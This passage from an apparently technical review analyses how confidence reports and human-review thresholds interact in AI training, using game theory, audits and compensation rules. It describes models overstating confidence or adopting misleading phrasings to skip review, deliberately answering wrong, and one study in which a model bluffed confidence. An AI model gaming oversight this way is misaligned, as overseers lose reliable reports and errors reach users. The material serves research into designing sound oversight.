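If a separate companion model estimates confidence, confidence training doesn't change the model that answers. Training the answering model on its task still affects the companion, because it changes the hidden states that the companion uses as input.

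### The policy can learn to write answers that look safe

Separating the estimator from the policy removes the reward for changing the confidence number directly, but the policy can still change the estimator's input. Suppose a pipeline treats unreviewed answers as correct, and the policy can phrase an answer in two ways. Both versions are right 70% of the time, but the estimator gives one 0.7 and the other 0.85. The first goes to an expert and receives an average reward of 0.7, while the second skips review and receives 1. Training therefore favors the second phrasing, even though the estimator has no incentive to misreport and the policy never states a confidence.

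The answering model could realistically influence a separate confidence estimate through its phrasing. Xiao and colleagues found that their estimators predicted correctness better from a full response than from the chosen answer alone, so the estimators were using how the model explained its answer. This is useful when the phrasing reflects real doubt, but training can change the phrasing so that it no longer does.

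Random audits would eventually show that the safer-looking answers are right only 70% of the time, and the estimator could learn to lower its estimates for them, but the policy could then find another misleading style. A more lasting fix is to score the first draft and weight audited answers so that the average task reward is the same with or without review. Both phrasings would then earn 0.7. None of these training experiments used the estimator in a review rule that affected the policy's reward, so they don't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit such a rule.

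### An estimator can go stale

One defense is to freeze the estimator so that training can't alter it. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen scorer and a frozen copy of the original model to judge whether the written reasoning of the model being trained is faithful. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade student work, also reads expected marks from a frozen copy. If it read them from the model being trained, that model could reduce its penalty by shifting those marks instead of grading better.

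But a frozen estimator may become inaccurate as the policy changes. If it learned that a certain kind of answer is right 60% of the time, and training raises that to 85%, it will keep sending those answers to review. If the policy learns a misleading style, the estimator can't learn to discount it. *EDIT* checked for drift by comparing the policy's expected marks with those of the frozen copy on 200 test outputs. The average divergence was small, at 0.026, compared with 0.064 for a policy trained without the extra penalty. This check only measures whether the two models agree, so a designer also needs new verdicts to know whether the estimates are still accurate.

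The alternative is to keep training the estimator. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) updates its estimator alongside the policy but stops the estimator's gradients from reaching the policy's weights. The estimator stays current as long as it receives new verdicts. In a review system, this again requires random audits of high-confidence answers.

A new subject can make an estimator unreliable even if the policy hasn't changed. Li and colleagues trained a small estimator on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model as it read mathematics questions. Its calibration error was 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on code. Xiao and colleagues found a milder problem when they applied an estimator trained on MMLU to trivia questions. It still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for one trained on trivia. Adjusting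 its estimates with 5% of the new data, or about 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. A modest random audit can therefore recalibrate an estimator that still ranks answers well, but this kind of adjustment can't fix a poor ranking.

Some signals of reliability may need fewer verdicts. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) keeps a model's work up to the final answer, samples several short answers from that point and measures how often they agree. Agreement still predicted correctness after reinforcement learning substantially changed the model's behavior, so the method uses agreement to update an estimator without new labels. But the samples can agree on a wrong answer. In the small trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

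### What an outside estimator may miss

A model might detect problems in its own work that an outside estimator can't. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model may benefit from access to the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They hadn't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own outputs than about another model's.

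*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that, among wrong answers, a model's stated confidence predicted how it would respond when asked to verify its answer (0.737), while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481). An estimator given only token probabilities would miss the signal in stated confidence, but one that also uses the model's hidden states might detect it.

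In direct comparisons, models have shown little advantage in predicting their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, without showing them its answer. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When shown the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that on nearly every benchmark, the average confidence of 20 models predicted a model's correctness better than that model's own confidence did.

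A model can also be biased when judging its own answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared models' confidence in the same answer presented as their own and as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when presented as the model's own. An outside estimator, or the same model reading the answer as someone else's, may avoid some of this bias.

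These results come mostly from questions that other models could also answer. When the policy is the strongest model available and its work is hard to check, an outside estimator may lack the information to spot its errors, and any evidence about correctness that is available only from the policy becomes more valuable.

### Joint training or separation

Joint training has practical advantages. The model can report its confidence wherever it runs, while a companion needs access to the model's hidden states. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR also handled unfamiliar subjects better than the separate classifier. Joint training doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains for both accuracy and calibration, and reports accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

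A model's confidence estimates can also help it learn to answer. Fan and colleagues compute confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of having the model write a number, so training can correct the estimate directly, without sampling noise. They then give more weight to answers whose outcomes were surprising, such as confident mistakes. This weighting improved accuracy on both mathematics and code. A fully separate estimator wouldn't provide this benefit unless the designer fed its estimates back into the answering model's training.

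But none of these experiments included human review. When review can change the reward for an answer, a separate estimator removes the answering model's direct incentive to misreport its confidence. A designer can also retrain the estimator on audited answers without risking the answering model's accuracy.

A system can also combine the two by giving the estimator the model's stated confidence as an input. If random audits show that answers reported at 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the estimator can learn to treat 0.9 as 0.7. This works only while the reports vary with accuracy. If the model reports 0.9 for every answer, the estimator has to rely on its other inputs.

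## Whether honest reporting can be an equilibrium

So far, the review rule has stayed fixed and only the model's reports have adapted. An overseer can adapt too, for example by raising the threshold when confident answers turn out to be wrong, and the new threshold changes which report earns the model the most. An *equilibrium* is a combination of reports and a review rule in which the reports earn the model the most given the rule, and the rule minimizes the overseer's loss given the reports.

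If the expert is always right and one error is as bad as five reviews, the overseer's best response to honest reports is to review every answer with reported confidence below 0.8. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium if it is also the model's best response to that rule.

### The misreporting band

Suppose avoiding review is worth 0.04 to the model on any answer, and every answer gets a verdict and a Brier reward with a weight of 1. As before, a gain of 0.04 offsets the penalty for a misreport of up to 0.2, so the model does best by reporting 0.8 whenever p is between 0.6 and 0.8.

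The width of this band is the square root of the gain divided by the Brier weight. Narrowing it to 0.02 requires a weight of 100, but with any weight above 1, the model can score higher on some questions by deliberately answering wrong.

| Brier weight | Width of the band | Deliberate errors pay when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | never |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

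In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, a weight of 1 would let all 300 answers with p = 0.7 skip review. This would raise the number of errors that get through from 20 to 110, even though the incentive is worth only 4% as much as a right answer.

### No finite budget removes the band

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that this problem is general. In their example, a city asks climate scientists how likely a flood is before it decides how much to spend on barriers. Some have ties to construction companies, and others own land that the barriers would make less valuable. The city pays them with a strictly proper scoring rule, up to a fixed budget.

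Whatever payments and decision rule the city chooses, the scientists can hold beliefs that lead to a different decision from the one the city would make if it knew those beliefs. When their outside interests are small, the difference is at least about

(1/16) × (total outside interest ÷ budget) × sensitivity,

where sensitivity measures how strongly the intended decision responds to beliefs. If the decision jumps by an amount d at some point, the difference is at least d/16 for any finite budget and any outside interest above zero. A review threshold is a jump of this kind, since the chance of review falls from 1 to 0.

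The band remains because the gain from a misreport can grow faster than the penalty. Suppose the designer replaces the threshold with a ramp, so that the chance of review falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a range of width w. A model that overstates its confidence by x then gains 0.04 × x/w and loses x² under the Brier reward, so its best misreport is x = 0.02/w.

If w = 0.4, the model overstates its confidence by 0.05, which lowers the chance of review by 12.5 percentage points. If w = 0.2, it overstates its confidence by 0.1, which lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. Halving the width w doubles both the overstatement and the effect of each unit of overstatement, so the drop in the chance of review quadruples.

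Wüthrich and colleagues reduce misreporting by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to reports. Applied to the earlier tickets, their method spreads half the total weight evenly and puts the other half on the ramp. With w = 0.2, the weight rises from 2 to 6 on the ramp and falls to 1 elsewhere. The misreport shrinks from 0.1 to 0.033, and its effect on the chance of review falls from 50 percentage points to 17. They prove that no method can do much better for a family of decisions that respond linearly to reports within limits.

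Concentrating the weight also helps with a hard threshold. Suppose the designer halves the Brier weight to 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.5 for a right answer reported below 0.8 and a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer reported at 0.8 or above. For an answer with p = 0.8, the expected loss from these penalties is 0.4 on either side of the threshold, so the rule stays proper. For an answer with p = 0.7, it is 0.35 below the threshold and 0.6 above it.

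With a gain of 0.04 from avoiding review, the band now runs only from about 0.784 to 0.8, which is narrower than with a Brier weight of 100. The model also doesn't benefit from deliberate errors. However, it has less incentive to try, because an honest model below the threshold earns p²/2 instead of p².

### Moving the threshold instead

An overseer may not need honest reports, as long as the right answers go to review. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an overseer who can't change the confidence score and chooses only how approval depends on the report. It proves that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the overseer's best approval rule gives the model a reason to misreport. But the overseer can predict the misreporting and allow for it.

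Suppose avoiding review is worth 0.01 and the Brier weight is 1, so the model will overstate its confidence by up to 0.1 to skip review. The overseer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. On an answer with p = 0.75, the model would lose 0.0225 by claiming 0.9, more than the 0.01 gain, so it reports 0.75. On an answer with p = 0.85, it would lose only 0.0025, so it reports 0.9. The answers that skip review are then exactly those with p of at least 0.8, as they would be under honest reporting with the original threshold. Reports in the review queue are still honest, so the expert can rank them.

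A gradual rule can also work, but it has to be steep. In this example, the chance of review can fall from 1 to 0 as reported confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.9. If the chance falls more slowly, some answers get the wrong review decision.

This remedy works only if the gain divided by the Brier weight is at most (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, because the threshold can't exceed 1. The overseer must also know the gain. If the gain is really 0.02 and the threshold is 0.9, answers with p as low as 0.76 skip review.

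Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that approval is worth the same for every answer. In a pipeline that accepts unreviewed answers as correct, avoiding review is worth 1 − p, which is largest for the answers least likely to be correct. Even with the threshold at 1.0, sorting answers correctly then requires a Brier weight of 5. At that weight, a deliberate error earns more than an honest attempt whenever p is below 0.8, which covers every answer that should be reviewed. Moving the threshold can offset a small remaining incentive to avoid review, but it can't fix a badly designed task reward.

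### Thresholds that follow the reports

An overseer who adjusts the threshold step by step may stop too early. If the gain is again 0.04, values of p are evenly spread, and the threshold is 0.8, then the answers reported at exactly 0.8 have p between 0.6 and 0.8. They are right only 70% of the time, so the overseer raises the threshold.

When the threshold is 0.9, the answers reported at the threshold have p between 0.7 and 0.9 and are right 80% of the time. Reviewing them would save no more than it costs, so the overseer has no reason, based on the current reports, to raise the threshold further. Yet half of these answers have p below 0.8 and should go to review.

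Raising the threshold to 1.0 would sort every answer correctly. Both thresholds are part of an equilibrium, though at 1.0 the overseer must also be ready to review reports between 0.8 and 1.0, which the model no longer makes. To reach the better equilibrium, the overseer must anticipate how the model will change its reports in response to the threshold, instead of treating them as fixed.

Once the model's weights are fixed after training, the overseer can choose a review threshold from the observed accuracy at each reported confidence level. But no threshold can separate answers with the same reported confidence. If training has taught the model to report 0.8 whenever its actual confidence is between 0.6 and 0.8, the overseer has to review all of these answers or none.

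### A trainer can change the whole reward

A trainer controls the model's whole training reward, whereas the city in the flood example can't take away a scientist's land. If skipping review adds 0.04 to the model's reward, the trainer can subtract 0.04 from the reward for every unreviewed answer. This is the earlier remedy from Boutilier, a *compensation rule*, and it removes the band completely.

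With a compensation rule, an overseer could also raise or lower the threshold as the workload changes, and honest reporting would still earn the most. Boutilier points out that the expert doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as the client promises to deduct the value of whatever decision follows.

Some of the difficulties with human experts disappear in training. An expert who expects to lose money can refuse to take part, so a client may have to offer extra compensation. A model in training can't refuse, and the trainer can add a constant to its reward or subtract one without changing which report is best.

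Even a rough estimate of the gain is useful. If deducting the estimate leaves a net gain of 0.0004, the band shrinks to 0.02 at a Brier weight of 1. Without the deduction, a band that narrow would require a weight of 100.

The trainer can deduct an incentive only if it comes from the reward and the pipeline can measure it. When a lenient scorer accepts wrong answers, the deduction depends on whether each accepted answer was right, so the trainer needs verdicts or weighted audits. The deduction also can't cover incentives from outside the current reward, such as those from later training on user approval or from a previously learned goal of working without supervision. Lovén and Tarkoma leave out compensation for similar reasons: the score may come from a reward model that someone else has already trained, and the overseer may have no way to deduct the value of approval.

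Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, treat a reward for acting without approval as part of the problem. They prove that when some tasks exceed a model's reliable competence, it can't have the most helpful actions, calibrated reports and full autonomy all at once. If the chance of approval rises in direct proportion to the report, the best report under the Brier score is too high by

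(weight on autonomy) ÷ (2 × weight on calibration),

for a task worth 1. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the model would report 0.7 when p = 0.6. One of their two ways out is to separate the roles of acting and reporting, and the other is commitment. Both keep the best actions and calibrated reports, and give up autonomy on doubtful tasks. For a trainer who wants those tasks to go to review anyway, that is a small sacrifice.

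### Shares in the outcome

Compensation makes reports honest for a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who both recommends an action and predicts its result. A Brier-style reward for the prediction can lead to bad recommendations. If the best action has five equally likely results, an honest prediction earns 0.2 on average. An honest prediction for a bad action with a certain result earns 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

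They prove that a rule encourages honesty about both the best action and its expected value only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's outcome. Each share pays in proportion to how well things turn out. The expert then wants the client to take the best action, and the number of shares the expert buys at various prices reveals the value they expect from it. The prices must not depend on which action the expert recommends. Such rules can't strictly reward an accurate prediction of anything else about the outcome, such as how variable it is.

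For a yes/no verdict, a share is the earlier ticket that pays 1 if the answer is right. Under Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward, a model that reports c in effect holds 2c shares in its own answer. If the Brier reward counts double, it holds 4c − 1 shares, which is negative whenever c is below 0.25, so the model earns a higher reward when its answer is wrong. The requirement that an expert never hold a negative number of shares therefore matches Tan and colleagues' condition that an honest model's reward should rise with p.

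In a review system, the designer has to decide which outcome determines the value of the model's shares. Shares in the final text, minus the cost of review, give the model the same interest as the overseer in when to ask for review, but the model again has less reason to make an effort because it gets credit for corrections. Shares in the first draft avoid that problem and leave the review decision to a program. Shares in the final outcome are more suitable when nobody will correct the model's work.

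### Checking the claims that people are tempted to fake

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows the return on a project and an investor who can learn it only by paying for an audit. The firm has an incentive to understate the return so that it owes less.

If audits follow a fixed rule, the firm must owe the same amount for every unaudited return, because otherwise it would always report the one with the smallest payment. Townsend finds that the best contract audits only low returns. This contract resembles a bond, on which a firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy and opens its books. The constant reward K for unreviewed answers came from the same reasoning.

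The contract works because it audits the claims that a firm would be tempted to fake. A review threshold does the same when the model gains from review, because the model then has an incentive to understate its confidence, and the expert checks low reports. When the model gains from avoiding review, it has an incentive to overstate its confidence, and the threshold leaves all high reports unchecked. Review also reveals less than Townsend's audit, which shows the exact return. A verdict shows only whether an answer was right, which can't prove that a report of 0.9 was dishonest.

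Townsend also shows that random audits can make both sides better off than a fixed rule, and calls this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out how many random audits are needed to keep reports honest. In its example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can retest some of them.

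If a retest reveals a student's true score exactly, the teacher's best method is to give everyone at least a minimum grade and retest higher claims more often. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 and the worst punishment is a grade of 0. The teacher then retests 37.5% of students who claim 0.8 and 50% of those who claim 1. A student who falsely claims 0.8 avoids a retest 62.5% of the time, so their average grade is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the minimum. If the teacher can give a grade of −1, retesting 17% of the students who claim 0.8 is enough. A higher minimum also reduces the number of retests needed, but it gives weak students more than they earned. With the score distribution of the SAT, a US college admissions test, the teacher could retest 20% of students and keep the average excess over what students earned below 5% of the grade.

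When a retest is noisy, as a single right-or-wrong verdict is, the teacher can't treat a low result as proof of lying. Meir and colleagues offer a method that audits a report of c with probability c. It pays c + 1/4 without an audit, and with one it pays 5/4 for a right answer and −3/4 for a wrong one. The average is

1/4 + p² − (c − p)²,

which is RLCR's average reward plus a constant. No rare penalty of 20 is necessary, because the audits are frequent. But this method checks 95% of answers reported at 0.95, the ones an overseer least needs to correct. Audits prevent exaggeration by checking high reports, while corrections save the most on low ones, so a review system needs both.

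*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) adds a fixed limit on the number of audits. The best method then combines random audits of selected claims with deliberate changes to what people receive. Similarly, an overseer with too few experts might have to reduce the reward for high confidence as well as audit high-confidence reports.

### Why audits require a commitment

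Weighted audits can make honest reporting the model's best choice, but the overseer may then want to stop auditing. In the batch of 1,000, honest high-confidence answers are wrong 5% of the time. Auditing one of these answers costs as much as 0.2 errors but catches only 0.05 errors on average, so audits look wasteful if the overseer counts only the errors they catch.

If the overseer stops auditing, the model again gains by exaggerating its confidence. Audits become worthwhile only when 20% of the high-confidence answers are wrong. By then, the model could be reporting high confidence on 120 of the 300 hard answers as well as the 400 easy ones. Honest reports with audits are therefore not an equilibrium under the strict definition, because the overseer's best response to honest reports is to stop auditing.

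The solution is for the overseer to commit to an audit rate and keep to it even when the audits find almost nothing. This is easier in training than in most economic settings, because a developer can fix the rate in the code before the run begins. The overseer may still break the commitment if the budget is cut or the experts are busy.

### When the overseer ignores the reports

There is also an equilibrium, which economists call *babbling*, in which confidence reports are useless. Suppose the model reports the same confidence for every answer. The overseer learns nothing from the reports and does best by ignoring them. If there is no confidence reward, the model then has no reason to report anything more informative.

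In the batch of 1,000, an overseer who ignores the reports should review everything, since 32% of the answers are wrong. The loss from doing so equals that of 200 missed errors. With honest reports, the overseer reviews 600 answers and misses 20 errors, for a total loss equal to that of 140 missed errors. If only 10% of answers were wrong overall, an overseer without useful reports would review none of them.

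A strictly proper reward on every answer rules out a babbling equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information and the overseer ignores them. If the overseer ignored the reports, they couldn't affect review, so the model would earn the most by reporting honestly. The reports would then be informative, and the overseer would have a reason to use them. Using them brings back the incentive to misreport, but the model misreports only when its confidence is near the review threshold, so the reports still carry information.

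*The Confidence Game* studies the case without such a reward, where the user can't pay the agent for accuracy and can only stop giving it work. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The failure wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent could bluff without penalty. When the agent's reputation is poor enough, the user ignores every report and does the task herself.

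The user also doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded unless she delegates, so an agent can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and not getting the task. In equilibrium, this underreporting occurs only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. The game is closer to a deployed product whose maker earns money from use than to a training pipeline with verdicts.

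### Reviewers who get tired

The overseer's best rule also depends on how many answers the experts have to check. Suppose an expert team repairs 90% of errors when it reviews 600 answers a day and 60% when it reviews 1,000. With honest reports, the team reviews 600 answers and repairs 270 of the 300 errors in them. If the model sends all 1,000 answers in the batch to review, the team sees 320 errors but repairs only 192.

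Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for a system that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The test used 125 actions that Turan labeled by hand, many of them ambiguous or disguised. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

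| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending every answer to review did worse than sending the best share. This result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Turan did not measure real reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual teams. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* does include studies with people.

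Turan simulated an attacker who exploits a tired reviewer by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. A model that falsely reports low confidence on easy answers would tire reviewers in the same way, even without an attacker.

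Expert fatigue can also produce an equilibrium. In the earlier pipeline that accepts 40% of wrong answers and gives credit for corrections, confidence reports drift down while fresh experts repair 60% of errors. The low reports lengthen the queue, the experts tire and their repair rate falls. Once it drops below 40%, reports rise, the queue shrinks and the experts recover. The system tends toward a workload at which the experts repair only 40% of errors. The task reward then neither favors nor penalizes honesty, so the model's reports can still be inaccurate.

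### How closely models follow the predictions

*The Confidence Game* provides the best direct comparison between a language model's behavior and an equilibrium. It gave the model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. When told it would probably fail, the model claimed high confidence 56% of the time. It almost never understated its confidence on tasks it would probably complete. Where theory predicts that an agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 71.6% of the time.

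The model's choices mostly fitted its own expectations. When it predicted different payoffs for the two reports, it chose the one with the higher predicted payoff 95.2% of the time. But it put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at 67.8% on average, when she was certain to do so. It therefore followed the direction of the incentive but underestimated its size. The models in You et al. also responded only weakly to the fees stated in their prompts.

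The incentive also affected reports on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own accuracy. Its average overconfidence doubled from 0.096 to 0.192. Among answers it reported with at least 0.9 confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 13.2% to 26.0%.

A better threshold could undo only part of this damage. *The Confidence Game* estimates that a user who trusted the model's reports in the simpler game would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model misreported could recover only 29% of that loss. The rest came from information that the reports no longer contained.

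Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 configurations by sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The results strongly supported all five hypotheses and replicated on two more families of open models. This method selects outputs without changing the model's weights. If some samples overstate confidence and the reward favors those, selection will pick them almost automatically. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the incentive but doesn't show how much training would change a model's behavior.

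Training may not reach the misreporting equilibrium even when the reward favors it. With a gain of 0.04, an answer with p = 0.65 earns more when reported at 0.8 than at 0.65, but every report between the two earns less than the honest one. If the model's reports vary only slightly around 0.65, they never reach 0.8, and training pushes them back toward 0.65. The model could then stay honest across most of the misreporting band, except close to the threshold.

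Language models often report varied, round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, which makes the jump easier to find during training. Lovén and colleagues prove that if reports follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that covers every possible value, a Brier reward plus any reward for autonomy pulls training away from calibration. A real model's reports may not have that shape, and a network that learns to exaggerate on answers near the threshold may also exaggerate on similar answers elsewhere. The equilibrium shows which reports the reward favors, but how many of them a model adopts also depends on which reports it tries during training and how it generalizes.
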